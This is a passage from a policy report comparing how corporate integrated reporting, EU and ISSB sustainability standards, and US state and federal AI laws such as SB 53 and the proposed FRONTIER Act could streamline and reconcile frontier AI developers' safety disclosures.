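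Models also cannot supply what a company has left out. If a developer publishes a test score without the settings behind it, or redacts the argument for a safety rating, a model lacks that information just as a human reader does, and its confident summary may hide the gap. Models can misjudge what matters too, and their judgments in Zhu's study often differed from the human researcher's. The most capable models come from the companies whose disclosures they would be checking. A careful reader would use models from at least two developers and look up the passages they cite.

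Companies also change what they disclose when software reads their filings. After the SEC required some companies to label the figures in their footnotes so that software could read them, those companies disclosed more figures than similar companies not yet covered, which helps readers if the extra figures are useful. But Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues found in 2023 that companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads avoided words that the software counts as negative. AI developers know better than most companies how a language model will summarise a document, and can test the wording on their own models before publishing.

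Machine reading therefore weakens the case for page limits more than the case for clear disclosure. A regulator could let developers publish as much detail as they like, provided it stays online and software can compare each version with the last. People would still need a short statement of the main judgement, written by someone at the company who is responsible for it, because an attorney general could not hold the company to summaries that readers generate for themselves.

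## What happened when companies combined their reports

An obvious remedy for overlapping company reports is to merge them. Companies have tried this since about 2010 by publishing an integrated report, a single concise account that connects their financial results with their strategy, governance and effects on society and nature. By January 2021, about 2,500 companies in more than 70 countries were using the main framework for these reports. South Africa's stock exchange added integrated reporting to its listing rules, so researchers can also study companies that might never have adopted it voluntarily.

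### What integrated reporting set out to fix

As interest in companies' social and environmental conduct grew, many companies began to publish a separate report about it. Bernardi and Stark (2018), in *Environmental, social and governance disclosure, integrated reporting*, write that readers usually complained that they could not connect these reports with the rest of the business. Suppose a mining company describes its water use in one report and its plans for a mine in a dry region in another. Both reports may be accurate, but investors have to notice for themselves that the mine might run out of water.

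The International Integrated Reporting Council, founded in 2010, published its framework in 2013. Companies that follow it explain how they create value from six "capitals": money, buildings and equipment, knowledge, people, relationships, and nature. One guiding principle is connectivity, which means showing how the things that affect the company's success depend on one another. Barth, Cahan and colleagues point out in *Textual dimensions of sustainability information, stock price informativeness, and proprietary costs* (2024) that putting two existing reports in one document does not achieve this. Another principle is conciseness, which means using as few words as possible, preferring plain language to jargon, and avoiding boilerplate.

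These two principles can conflict, because a connected report needs material that many annual reports had lacked, such as the company's strategy and its relations with the people it affects. The council also hoped to change how companies worked. To write a connected report, the staff who handle finance, strategy and the environment have to work out how their subjects affect one another, which might help the company make better decisions.

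### How South Africa made it a listing rule

South Africa's push for integrated reports began before the council existed. In 1993 its Institute of Directors set up a committee, chaired by Mervyn King, to raise standards of company management after apartheid. The committee's third report, in 2009, told companies to publish an integrated report. The Johannesburg Stock Exchange already required listed companies to apply the committee's code, so for financial years starting from March 2010 they had to publish an integrated report or explain why they had not.

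South Africa's integrated reporting requirement was not strict, though researchers usually call it a mandate. Mokabane and du Toit (2022), in *The value of integrated reporting in South Africa*, cite a 2013 letter in which the exchange said the report was not strictly mandatory and advised companies to "apply or explain". Even so, the accounting firm KPMG found that 97% of the companies it examined published an integrated report in 2011. They had little guidance, because South Africa had only a brief discussion paper on what such a report should contain until it endorsed the international framework in 2014.

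### Whether the reports became shorter

*Informing or obfuscating stakeholders* (Sinnewe, Yao and Zaman, 2021) compared reports that 195 companies published before and after they adopted integrated reporting, from 1997 to 2015. About half of the reports came from South Africa, and most of the others came from Europe and Australasia, where adoption was voluntary. Software counted the words in each report and measured boilerplate as the share of the text in sentences containing a four-word phrase common to many of the reports.

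| Change after adoption | South Africa | Voluntary adopters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Length of report | 42% shorter | 30% longer |
| Boilerplate | 52.7% less | 24.9% more |

The contrast probably makes the mandate look more effective than it was. South African reports started out longer, harder to read and with more boilerplate, so companies there had more to cut. The statistical model also appears to measure South Africa's change relative to the voluntary adopters' change. If so, South African reports shrank by less than 42% from their own starting point. The researchers also had relatively few reports from after adoption.

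South African reports were still long and repetitive under the mandate. Barth and colleagues examined 585 reports for 2011 to 2017 from 125 of the country's largest listed companies. The reports averaged 46,380 words, not far below the median American 10-K in 2013. On average, 29% of the words were in sentences that appeared elsewhere in the same report, about four times the share in the 10-K. In 40% of cases, the company also published a separate report on social responsibility, which the combined report was supposed to absorb.

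Sinnewe and colleagues suggest that voluntary adopters wrote more because they feared a short report would seem to hide bad news. Evidence from financial analysts gives this some support. Outside South Africa, analysts' profit forecasts were more accurate for companies that had made their reports longer and more complex, and analysts disagreed more about companies that had made theirs concise. In South Africa the pattern was reversed, and longer, more complex reports went with less accurate forecasts. That would fit the explanation, because no single company looks evasive if all companies shorten their reports at once. But the explanation doesn't account for why longer reports still attracted more analysts in South Africa, and the voluntary adopters' extra pages may simply have contained useful information.

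### Whether better reports went with better results

Mary Barth, Steven Cahan, Li Chen and Elmar Venter published the main study of report quality in 2017. They used scores from an annual award run by the accounting firm EY, for which academics at the University of Cape Town mark the reports of South Africa's 100 largest listed companies. An early draft of the study, *The Economic Consequences Associated with Integrated Report Quality*, describes how three judges scored each report against criteria based on the international framework and met to settle large disagreements. Scoring a report took between 30 minutes and four hours. EY kept the detailed score sheet secret so that companies would not write their reports to fit it.

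The researchers then compared companies with high and low scores and summarised the results in an article for IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants.

| Outcome | Meaning | Companies with better reports |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | How cheaply investors can trade the shares | Higher |
| Expected cash flow | The future cash implied by analysts' share price targets | Higher |
| Actual cash flow | The cash that the business later produced | Higher |
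| Investment efficiency | How well a company's investment matches its opportunities | Higher |
| Cost of capital | The return that investors demand | No clear difference |
| Accuracy of price targets | How close analysts' targets came to later share prices | No clear difference |

Higher liquidity suggests that outsiders learned something from the better reports, since traders accept a narrower gap between buying and selling prices when they worry less that someone else knows more. But analysts' price targets did not become more accurate, as we would expect if outsiders had come to understand these companies much better. The researchers think the higher cash flows came at least partly from better decisions inside the companies. Of the features the judges scored, connectivity, relations with stakeholders, materiality and conciseness contributed most to the results.

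Bernardi and Stark followed 41 South African companies from 2008 to 2012, covering the years before and after the listing rule. They used scores from the financial data company Bloomberg to measure how much each company disclosed about environmental, social and governance matters. Before the rule, companies that disclosed more were little or no easier for analysts to forecast. Afterwards, they were easier to forecast, mainly because of their environmental disclosures. This fits the idea that integration made existing facts more useful by connecting them with the business. However, the researchers did not measure how well each company had integrated its report, and they had no comparison group in a country without the rule.

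Two other studies of South African companies also found that profit forecasts were more accurate where reports were better. Zhou, Simnett and Green measured how closely reports from 2009 to 2012 followed the international framework. *The effect of integrated reporting quality on market liquidity* (Zúñiga, Pincheira and colleagues, 2020) used a different index for 2013 to 2015 and also found higher liquidity. These results are compatible with the 2017 study, because a forecast of next year's profits differs from a share price target, which also depends on market sentiment.

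Mokabane and du Toit's results were less encouraging. Using EY's published ratings for a longer period, 2011 to 2020, they found no significant relationship overall between the quality of a company's report and its financial performance. Larger companies wrote better reports, so the researchers suspected that companies produced them to look respectable. Their test was cruder than the one in the 2017 study, since it used five broad categories of quality and a weak statistical model. It doesn't overturn the earlier findings, but it makes it harder to claim that good reports improve financial performance.

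### How far to trust these findings

All of this evidence is correlational. A well-run company probably both invests sensibly and writes a clear report, even if the report has no effect on the investment. The 2017 study allowed for differences in governance, social performance and accounting quality, which helps, but no controls can fully capture good management. The researchers could not compare companies before and after the rule because some had started early and EY had not scored the earlier reports.

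The results also depend on who decides what a good report is. In their 2024 study, Barth and colleagues replaced the judges with software that scored seven features of the text, and treated longer reports as better. Sinnewe and colleagues counted length against a report, as the framework's principle of conciseness suggests. Both choices are defensible, but making a report longer could raise its score on one measure and lower it on the other.

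Companies whose reports the software scored higher had share prices that moved less in step with the rest of the market, a sign that investors had learned something specific to each company. This link disappeared in the more competitive industries. The framework lets a company leave out information that would seriously harm its competitive position, and companies with strong rivals may have done so. The same could happen in AI, where a few developers compete intensely and the state laws let them redact trade secrets.

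South Africa was the only country with a rule on combined reports when researchers did most of this work. A few industries, including mining and finance, make up most of its stock exchange, and environmental disclosures may tell an analyst more about a mine than about a software company. Zúñiga and colleagues warn that their results do not generalise to other countries.

### Merging the standard-setters

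While companies were merging their reports, the organisations that wrote the reporting standards merged too. In June 2021 the International Integrated Reporting Council combined with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an American body that wrote separate standards for each industry. In August 2022 the IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for international accounting standards, absorbed the combined organisation to support its new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on general sustainability disclosure (IFRS S1) and one on climate (IFRS S2). A company may put the information these standards require in an integrated report.

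This simplified matters, since one board now does work that had been split between several organisations. But the European Union was writing its own standards at the same time and adopted the first set in 2023. The EU's drafters talked to the international bodies and borrowed some of their ideas, including connectivity, which means that European companies must help readers see how the facts in their sustainability statements relate to each other and to the rest of their reporting.

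The two sets of standards share much of their vocabulary but serve different purposes. The ISSB writes its standards for investors and uses single materiality, which means a company reports a sustainability matter if it could affect the company's own prospects. The EU uses double materiality, which means a company must also report its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost the company anything. EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) describes the EU standards as serving both investors and other stakeholders.

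For example, a company might own a factory beside a river:

| Situation | Single materiality (ISSB) | Double materiality (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Floods are likely to close the factory for months | Report | Report |
| The factory poisons villagers' drinking water, and the company expects no lawsuits, fines or lost customers | Leave out | Report |
| The factory poisons the water, and the company expects an expensive lawsuit | Report | Report |

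Defenders of the investor's view reply that the second situation is rare, because serious harm to others tends to hurt the company eventually. IFRS S1 similarly treats a company's effects on society and nature as a source of risks to the company. That is often true, but it depends on victims being able to identify the company and make it pay. Even if the standards adopted the same definitions of pollution and the same units for measuring it, the factory's owner would still have to include the second situation in one report and could leave it out of the other.

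### What survived the EU's cuts

The EU has since cut its requirements heavily. A law published in February 2026 limited them to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). In July the Commission adopted shorter standards, which removed more than 60% of the mandatory items of information and more than 70% of mandatory and voluntary items combined. The Commission expects this to reduce each company's reporting costs by over 30%. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the new standards came into force on 10 November and apply to financial years starting in 2027, though companies may use them a year early.

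EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* lists double materiality among the principles that the EU kept, so the EU removed most of the individual items without giving up the purpose that separates its standards from the ISSB's. IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of company auditors, notes that the Commission considered the international standards when it made the cuts, but that a company following the EU's rules still does not automatically comply with IFRS S1 and S2.

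The same analysis warns that simplification may also delay some information or make it harder to compare, including data on hazardous substances, on social conditions among suppliers, and on which greenhouse gas emissions a company counts as its own. The Commission also gave companies another year before they must report in full on expected financial effects, according to *European Commission adopts delegated Acts on the simplified ESRS* by WPK, the German auditors' chamber. That information connects a sustainability problem with a company's finances, so the delay weakens the standards where integrated reporting was supposed to help most.

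The EU has limited duplication in the sustainability data that large companies request from their suppliers. A large company that reports under the EU rules cannot require a supplier to provide more than the EU's voluntary standard for smaller companies covers, so a small supplier can prepare one set of answers for all its customers. AI developers whose business customers each send a different safety questionnaire might welcome a similar limit, although a hospital may have good reasons to ask for more than a marketing firm does.

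The original standards first applied to large listed companies for the 2024 financial year, and much shorter ones will replace them from the 2027 financial year. An AI regulator that starts with a short list of items and adds to it when readers show a need would spare companies from building systems to collect data that they will soon no longer have to report.

### What merging could do for AI reports

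A combined AI report would reduce repetition only if it replaced an existing report. California, New York and Illinois already handle this sensibly by accepting a system card as the transparency report. If another government introduced an "integrated AI safety report" and left every existing duty in place, developers would probably do what many South African companies did and publish the new report alongside the old ones.

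The more promising benefit of combining reports is connecting test results to the decisions based on them. Anthropic's Firefox result, for example, is most useful if a reader can see in one place how the company went from that score, obtained without the sandbox, to the model's risk tier and safeguards. Readers now have to piece that reasoning together from a long card and a separate framework. The South African findings suggest that writing it out may also help the developer, because the staff who run the tests and those who approve the release would have to agree on how the results led to the decision. The evidence for such internal benefits comes from ordinary companies and is far from conclusive, but writing out the reasoning takes little effort.

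Shortening a report is harder for a developer acting alone. If Anthropic cut its card from 200 pages to 40 while OpenAI and Google kept theirs long, some readers would assume, perhaps correctly, that Anthropic had something to hide. A rule or agreement covering all the leading developers would remove that suspicion. South Africa's rule needed no fines. It only required companies to explain a refusal, and nearly all of them complied, perhaps because their competitors were complying and EY publicly ranked the results.

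A combined report can still contradict itself. In June 2026, Anthropic rated alignment risk as both "low" and "very low" in the same card. Merging documents also doesn't reconcile their definitions. If OpenAI combined its two safety frameworks, it would still have two thresholds for "severe harm", and would have to choose one or specify which it meant each time it used the term.

### When two purposes need two reports

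The river example suggests a test for whether two AI documents can be combined. If one reader needs a fact that could properly be left out for the other, the documents serve different purposes and are better kept separate.

Alphabet, which owns Google, must tell investors about material risks to its business, and its AI developers must tell the public about catastrophic risks from their models. Separate reports serve these readers better than a merged one, provided that both describe the same test results in the same way. Suppose tests show that a new model gives some help to people trying to build a biological weapon. Investors want to know what this could cost Alphabet. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of that size, and victims of an attack might never learn which model the attackers had used. The company's lawyers could therefore reasonably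 conclude that the result was not material to investors, even though it obviously matters to the public. A merged report that covered only what is material to investors could omit the result, while one that also covered what matters to the public would make investors search through hundreds of pages about biology and cyberattacks.

Business customers mainly need to know about the version on sale, including its safeguards, so the EU's separate documentation for them makes sense, even though some of its facts also appear in the system card.

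The public system card and the confidential model report that the EU requires both exist mainly to show whether a model endangers other people. Their main differences are in how much secret detail they contain and which risks they cover. A developer could write one full report for the AI Office, including a chapter on manipulation that the American states do not require, and publish a version with the sensitive passages removed. That would leave less room for contradictions than drafting two reports from scratch, and the AI Office could easily see what the public had not been told.

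In a shared report, a developer would still need to label some statements with the law whose definition they use. California and the EU define the risk from cyberattacks differently, so a developer may honestly reach opposite conclusions under the two laws.

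## Legal ways to make several regimes agree

A developer can say which law's definition it is using, but only lawmakers can change the definition or drop the duty. They have five main ways to bring overlapping disclosure laws into line:

- copy another law's text;
- set a federal minimum and let states go further;
- replace state law with federal law;
- accept compliance with one law as compliance with another;
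- refer in several laws to the same technical standard.

In 2026, members of Congress argued mostly about replacing state law. Accepting one regime's report in place of another's could remove some of the same duplication with less risk.

### Copying another law's text

So far, states have made their disclosure rules agree by copying one another, without negotiating a treaty or waiting for Congress. New York rewrote the RAISE Act on California's model and Illinois followed, so one system card can serve all three states. CSIS describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If those states also accepted the same card, their laws would add few documents for the public to read.

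Copying also spreads mistakes. California does not treat the theft of model weights as a reportable incident unless someone is hurt, so New York and Illinois don't either. Correcting this would take three separate amendments. If California alone added theft to its list, its law would improve but the three laws would no longer match.

New York's legislature could prevent such drift by adopting California's definitions "as amended from time to time", so that later changes applied automatically. But New York would then be giving part of its lawmaking to people its voters did not elect, and many state constitutions limit such delegation. An easier option would be for the agencies that review each state's definitions to publish joint recommendations, though their first reports are currently due in three different years.

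### A federal minimum

Congress set a national minimum for medical privacy. Federal rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 override conflicting state privacy laws, except where the state law protects patients more strictly.

A federal minimum does little to simplify compliance, because a hospital still has to compare federal and state law provision by provision. The comparison could be harder for AI developers. Suppose federal law required reports of a few serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state required reports of many more kinds of incident within 15 days. Neither law would be stricter in every respect, so a developer would have to follow both.

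The Clean Air Act partly solves this problem for cars. California can seek federal permission to set its own emission limits, and other states can adopt California's limits only if theirs are identical. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of limits, however many states want the stricter one. A similar clause in an AI law would let states go beyond the federal rule without each writing different requirements.

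*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal minimum that would remove some duplication. A developer that complied with federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirement. States could still demand more, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A federal regulator would publish every developer's safety framework in one catalogue. Frameworks would also have to cover harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code requires, so a single framework could come closer to meeting both US and EU requirements.

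The plan would also require developers to send the government confidential quarterly disclosures on how far they had automated their own AI research, and to report material changes within four business days. No state currently requires such reporting.

### Full preemption

Calorie counts on menus show the appeal and the danger of preemption. New York City made chain restaurants post calories in 2008, and other places followed with their own rules. In 2010 Congress required calorie counts from chains with 20 or more outlets and barred states and cities from imposing different requirements on them. A chain could then print one menu for the whole country.

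Congress had borrowed the idea from New York City, but the federal duty did not take effect until May 2018. When the city tried to enforce its own updated rules against chains in 2017, trade groups sued and the federal government supported them. The city agreed to wait, so the federal law temporarily prevented local enforcement.

Federal preemption can end duplication among the states, but Congress cannot change EU requirements. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to submit its framework and model report to the AI Office, so even a perfect federal law would leave the largest overlap, between US and EU rules, in place.

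### Federal proposals to December 2026

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it, according to CSIS. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

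In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt existing and future state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had a discussion draft meant to create "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update reported that House Democrats had introduced a rival bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to protect the states' power to legislate.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while imposing federal duties that LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, described the three state frontier laws as being "federalized", with state attorneys general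 still able to enforce the national standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The draft would also have displaced the California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. The company in the February 2027 example would then have published one description of its training data, the one the EU requires, instead of two. But the draft would have exempted developers below the frontier from training-data disclosure altogether, so the public would have lost information about their data, not just a duplicate description.

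Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the draft would turn a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction in the House on 23 July. The bill would preempt state duties only on outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The narrower scope persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, so its preemption would last until Congress changed it.

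Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some models. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Developers would presumably need records to show that they had met this design duty, but nobody outside the talks could tell whether the public would see those records.

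| Proposal | What happens to state disclosure duties | Effect on duplicate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | They stay in force unless a court strikes them down or a state gives way | None directly |
| House draft, June 2026 | Preempted for three years | One federal set replaces the state sets; California's training-data summary goes too |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preempted on catastrophic risk, with no end date | One federal set replaces most state filings, with new audits and assessments added |
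| Senate draft, as reported in September 2026 | Overridden | Unclear |
| ARI's blueprint | Stricter duties survive | Federal compliance satisfies equal or weaker state duties |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Of the proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed disclosure plan. A developer would still publish a framework and a transparency report, but it would send one summary of internal-use risk to a new official in the Commerce Department instead of three to the states. It would also send that official unredacted copies of anything it published with redactions, so that someone in the US government could read the redacted parts.

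Other duplication might survive. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements listing a developer's addresses, contacts and owners, and the bill requires nearly the same list. The ban on state risk disclosure may not cover these statements, because a list of owners contains no information about catastrophic risk. However, the clause on audits mentions state "registration" requirements, which a court might read as including the statements. Otherwise, a private developer would have to file the names of its owners with three governments.

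The largest developers would produce more documents than they do now. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. After each assessment the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would have seven more to judge the response. Within 30 days the developer would have to send the government its own report and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. The added documents would include an outsider's judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate, which system cards mostly lack.

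The bill would also correct two of the definitions that the states copied from one another. It would count the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, and require a report within 72 hours. It would also add help with building or releasing a "cyber weapon" to the routes to catastrophe. If a model makes human attackers much more effective, its developer could then no longer rule out catastrophic cyber risk in its US reports just because the model needs people to run the attack. The thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage would remain, so American and European answers could still differ, though less often.

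The transition is the weakest part. The bill gives no later starting date for preemption, while many of the federal duties start months after enactment. Suppose it became law on 1 March 2027:

| Duty | State law | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Preempted on 1 March 2027 | Required by 1 March 2028 |
| Report incidents | Preempted on 1 March 2027 | Reporting channel due by 28 August 2027 |
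| Publish a transparency report at release | Preempted on 1 March 2027 | Required at once |
| Obtain an independent audit | Illinois duty, due in 2028, preempted before it starts | Required by 1 March 2028 |

A developer that broke a promise in its framework in the summer of 2027 might face no penalty under either government's AI law. Most developers would probably keep their frameworks during the gap, but their promises would again be voluntary.

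The word "new" could change this result, because the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and a developer unsure of the outcome would have to comply with both state and federal duties until a court decided. The sponsors could avoid this by naming the three laws in the bill and keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applies.

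Trahan's office had defended the June draft as a single standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act keeps that idea but makes the states' role depend on the federal government. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers only after opting in under federal regulations, and the bill sets no deadline for writing those regulations. A state would also have to pause its case if the federal government sued over the same violations.

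The bill's honesty rule is also narrower than SB 53's. It bans knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports, while California penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document. General consumer protection laws would remain, so a state could still pursue some of these cases, but only by fitting them into a law written for other purposes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protections for safety staff would probably survive, because they govern how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses.

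### Accepting one report in place of another

SB 53 already contains a milder alternative to preemption. Its clause on incident reporting works in four steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow that federal standard.
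3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as having met the state's reporting duty.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has also broken California law.

The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent. California therefore gives up a duplicate report but keeps its power to penalise and to reverse the designation. New York and Illinois can also accept equivalent federal reports.

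The clause has not yet applied to anything, because Congress has not passed a federal duty to report AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act's duty would be a strong candidate, since its deadline is shorter than California's and its definition of an incident is wider. If Congress enacted that duty without preempting the states, all three states could accept the federal report. A developer would then file one report instead of three, just as it would under preemption, and a state could go back to requiring its own report if the federal duty became too weak.

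Under the clause, a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require anyone to send the report to California, so the state might know less about incidents than it does now. California should make receiving a copy of the report a condition of acceptance. Sending one would take the developer almost no extra work.

Accepting a report made for another regime works better for confidential reports than for public ones. If California accepted the EU's confidential model report in place of a public system card, the public would lose the system card, and only regulators in Brussels would see the fuller report. SB 53 avoids this problem because its acceptance clause covers only incident reports, which are already confidential.

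Securities regulators have tested acceptance on a larger scale. In November 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies to restate their results under American rules, but only if they followed the international accounting standards exactly as the international standard-setter issued them. Companies using a national variant still had to restate theirs. The SEC also waited until the American and international standard-setters had spent five years bringing their rules closer together.

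Investors had used the discarded figures. In 2008 the accounting researchers Lucy Chen and Heibatollah Sami reported that trading was heavier when a restatement revealed a larger difference between the two sets of rules. If investors had depended on these figures, removing them should have done some damage, perhaps by making shares harder to trade or forecasts less accurate.

Yongtae Kim, Haidan Li and Siqi Li looked for that damage in 2012. They found no significant decline after the change in how easily investors could trade the affected shares, and no significant effect on the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or on companies' cost of capital. Investors opened fewer of the affected companies' annual forms, as Kim, Pinto and Sul found, but they seem to have got what they needed elsewhere. The financial crisis began soon after the rule changed, which makes small effects hard to detect, so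 the evidence is better at ruling out a large loss of information than a small one.

The accounting precedent is encouraging for AI, within limits. Both sets of accounting rules were written for investors, and auditors checked accounts prepared under either. California's and the FRONTIER Act's incident reports serve the same purpose, so one could replace the other. But public system cards and confidential model reports have different readers, and researchers have no share prices from which to measure what those readers would lose if one document replaced the other.

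### A shared technical standard

Lawmakers can also keep separate laws that all refer to one standard. Medical device makers, for example, follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. The US Food and Drug Administration has based its rules on the 2016 edition since February 2026, and the EU treats compliance with its own version as evidence that a company meets parts of European law. A manufacturer can therefore run one quality system and show the same records to inspectors in both places.

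Rules that rely on the same standard can still diverge. The American rules name a particular edition, so if the standard changes, American regulators have to amend their rules, and Europe may adopt the new edition at a different time. Regulators also add their own requirements alongside the standard. If no standard exists yet, writing one can take years. European standards bodies, for example, missed their original 2025 target for the standards meant to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

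SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and the FRONTIER Act would ask about "widely-accepted" approaches. Neither names a standard, so two developers could comply by following different ones. The EU's AI Act ties compliance to standards more firmly, because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Until such a standard exists, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice.

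Test methods would be a good place to start. Governments that disagree about how much risk to allow could still agree on what a developer must record when it tests a model for cyberattack ability. The FRONTIER Act would let the new federal official set formats for reports, and that official could choose a format the AI Office also accepts. The developer could then put the same table in its American and European documents. A shared standard cannot settle what the developer must conclude from the table under each law, just as two sustainability laws can use the same measures of pollution and still require companies to answer different questions.

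ARI's blueprint gives developers a say in writing the rules because they have the deepest technical expertise, but it leaves the final decision to government so that the standard does not become an average of what companies already do. That is a real danger because most of the experts who could write a test standard work for the companies it would measure or depend on them for access.

### One national rule or several

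The states' best argument is that they have already tested ideas for Congress. According to CSIS, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was so controversial that none of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the requirement. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before those became law, but Illinois kept a version of it, and Obernolte and Trahan then put annual audits in their federal bill.

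The states learned what a legislature would pass, which is useful, but not what made developers safer or readers better informed. Their three laws are also nearly identical, so comparing them teaches little. Illinois's audits, which California and New York do not require, would provide the first real difference in outcomes to study, but under the FRONTIER Act they would never begin.

States also guard against a weak federal rule, or a federal government that doesn't enforce a strong one. Lack of enforcement is harder to legislate against, because Congress cannot make an administration bring cases. The best protection against it is a state attorney general who can sue without waiting for federal regulations.

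Supporters of a single standard point to the cost of complying with several laws. In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards". The cost of the current state laws seems modest for the companies that bear most of it, because they can reuse most of their documents. But they still have to pay for legal advice on three versions of a definition, and the cost would rise quickly if ten more states each wrote their own.

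Conflicting definitions do more harm than repeated filings, but so far the serious conflicts are between the United States and Europe. Federal preemption would mainly address conflicts that might later arise among the states. The risk of such conflicts is a legitimate reason to legislate early, because fifty definitions are easier to prevent than to repeal, but it is a weaker reason to displace state laws that mostly agree.

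The division of expert attention among states is a better argument for federal action than cost. Under the current laws, agencies in three states each need staff who can judge a summary of the risks from an unreleased model, and few people with that skill want to work for a state emergency agency. Trahan's office put the 2026 appropriation for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, at $15 million, and the June draft would have raised it to $100 million a year. One well-staffed office would probably notice more in these reports than three small ones, provided the states could see what it received.

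Congress could get most of that benefit without preempting state law, by creating the federal office and the duty to report incidents to it, then inviting states to accept those reports. Developers would object that a state could still refuse. If Congress wants the certainty of preemption, it should at least keep each state duty in force until the federal one starts, and let states enforce the federal duty from that day.

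## Designing disclosures that readers can compare and check

Even if Congress and the states agreed on one set of definitions, a developer could still meet its duties with a long card in which few readers could find what they needed. Developers can start to fix this without waiting for a legislature. One workable design has five parts:

- a common core that states each fact once;
- short annexes for what only one law requires;
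- a public layer and a confidential layer of the same text;
- fixed fields for test results;
- a list of every changed commitment, with a redline.

Nobody has tested the whole design on readers. The case for it is based on the failures of existing documents and a few partial examples.

### A common core with annexes

The core would hold the facts that mean the same thing under every law, such as the model's release date and intended uses, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's judgement of each risk. Each paragraph would keep the same number in later versions, and the company's summaries and filings would quote or cite it instead of paraphrasing it. Anthropic's June 2026 mix-up between "low" and "very low" would have been harder to make if the summary had copied its rating from the core.

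If a company states a fact once for every regulator, a mistake reaches all of them, but the company can correct it in one place. The legal effect is more worrying, because when a sentence counts towards four laws, the company's lawyers will want it to be safe under all four, and the easiest way to do that is to make it vague. A measurement such as "The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts" is hard to soften without making it false, so the core should contain measurements and decisions, and leave legal conclusions to the annexes.

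Each annex would name one law, give its definitions and answer only its extra questions. For example, the EU annex would cover manipulation and the forecast of higher risk tiers. A company could misuse an annex to hide an awkward qualification. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI put the extra condition on its safeguards in a note far from the sentence about "activating" them. So an annex should be able to add a fact or apply a definition but not qualify the core, which should contain anything that would change a reader's view of the main judgement.

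Few people will read even the core from start to finish. Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote each chapter introduction in *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, so that readers could get the chapter's central argument from it alone. A system card could open its account of each risk with a similar introduction.

### METR's crosswalk

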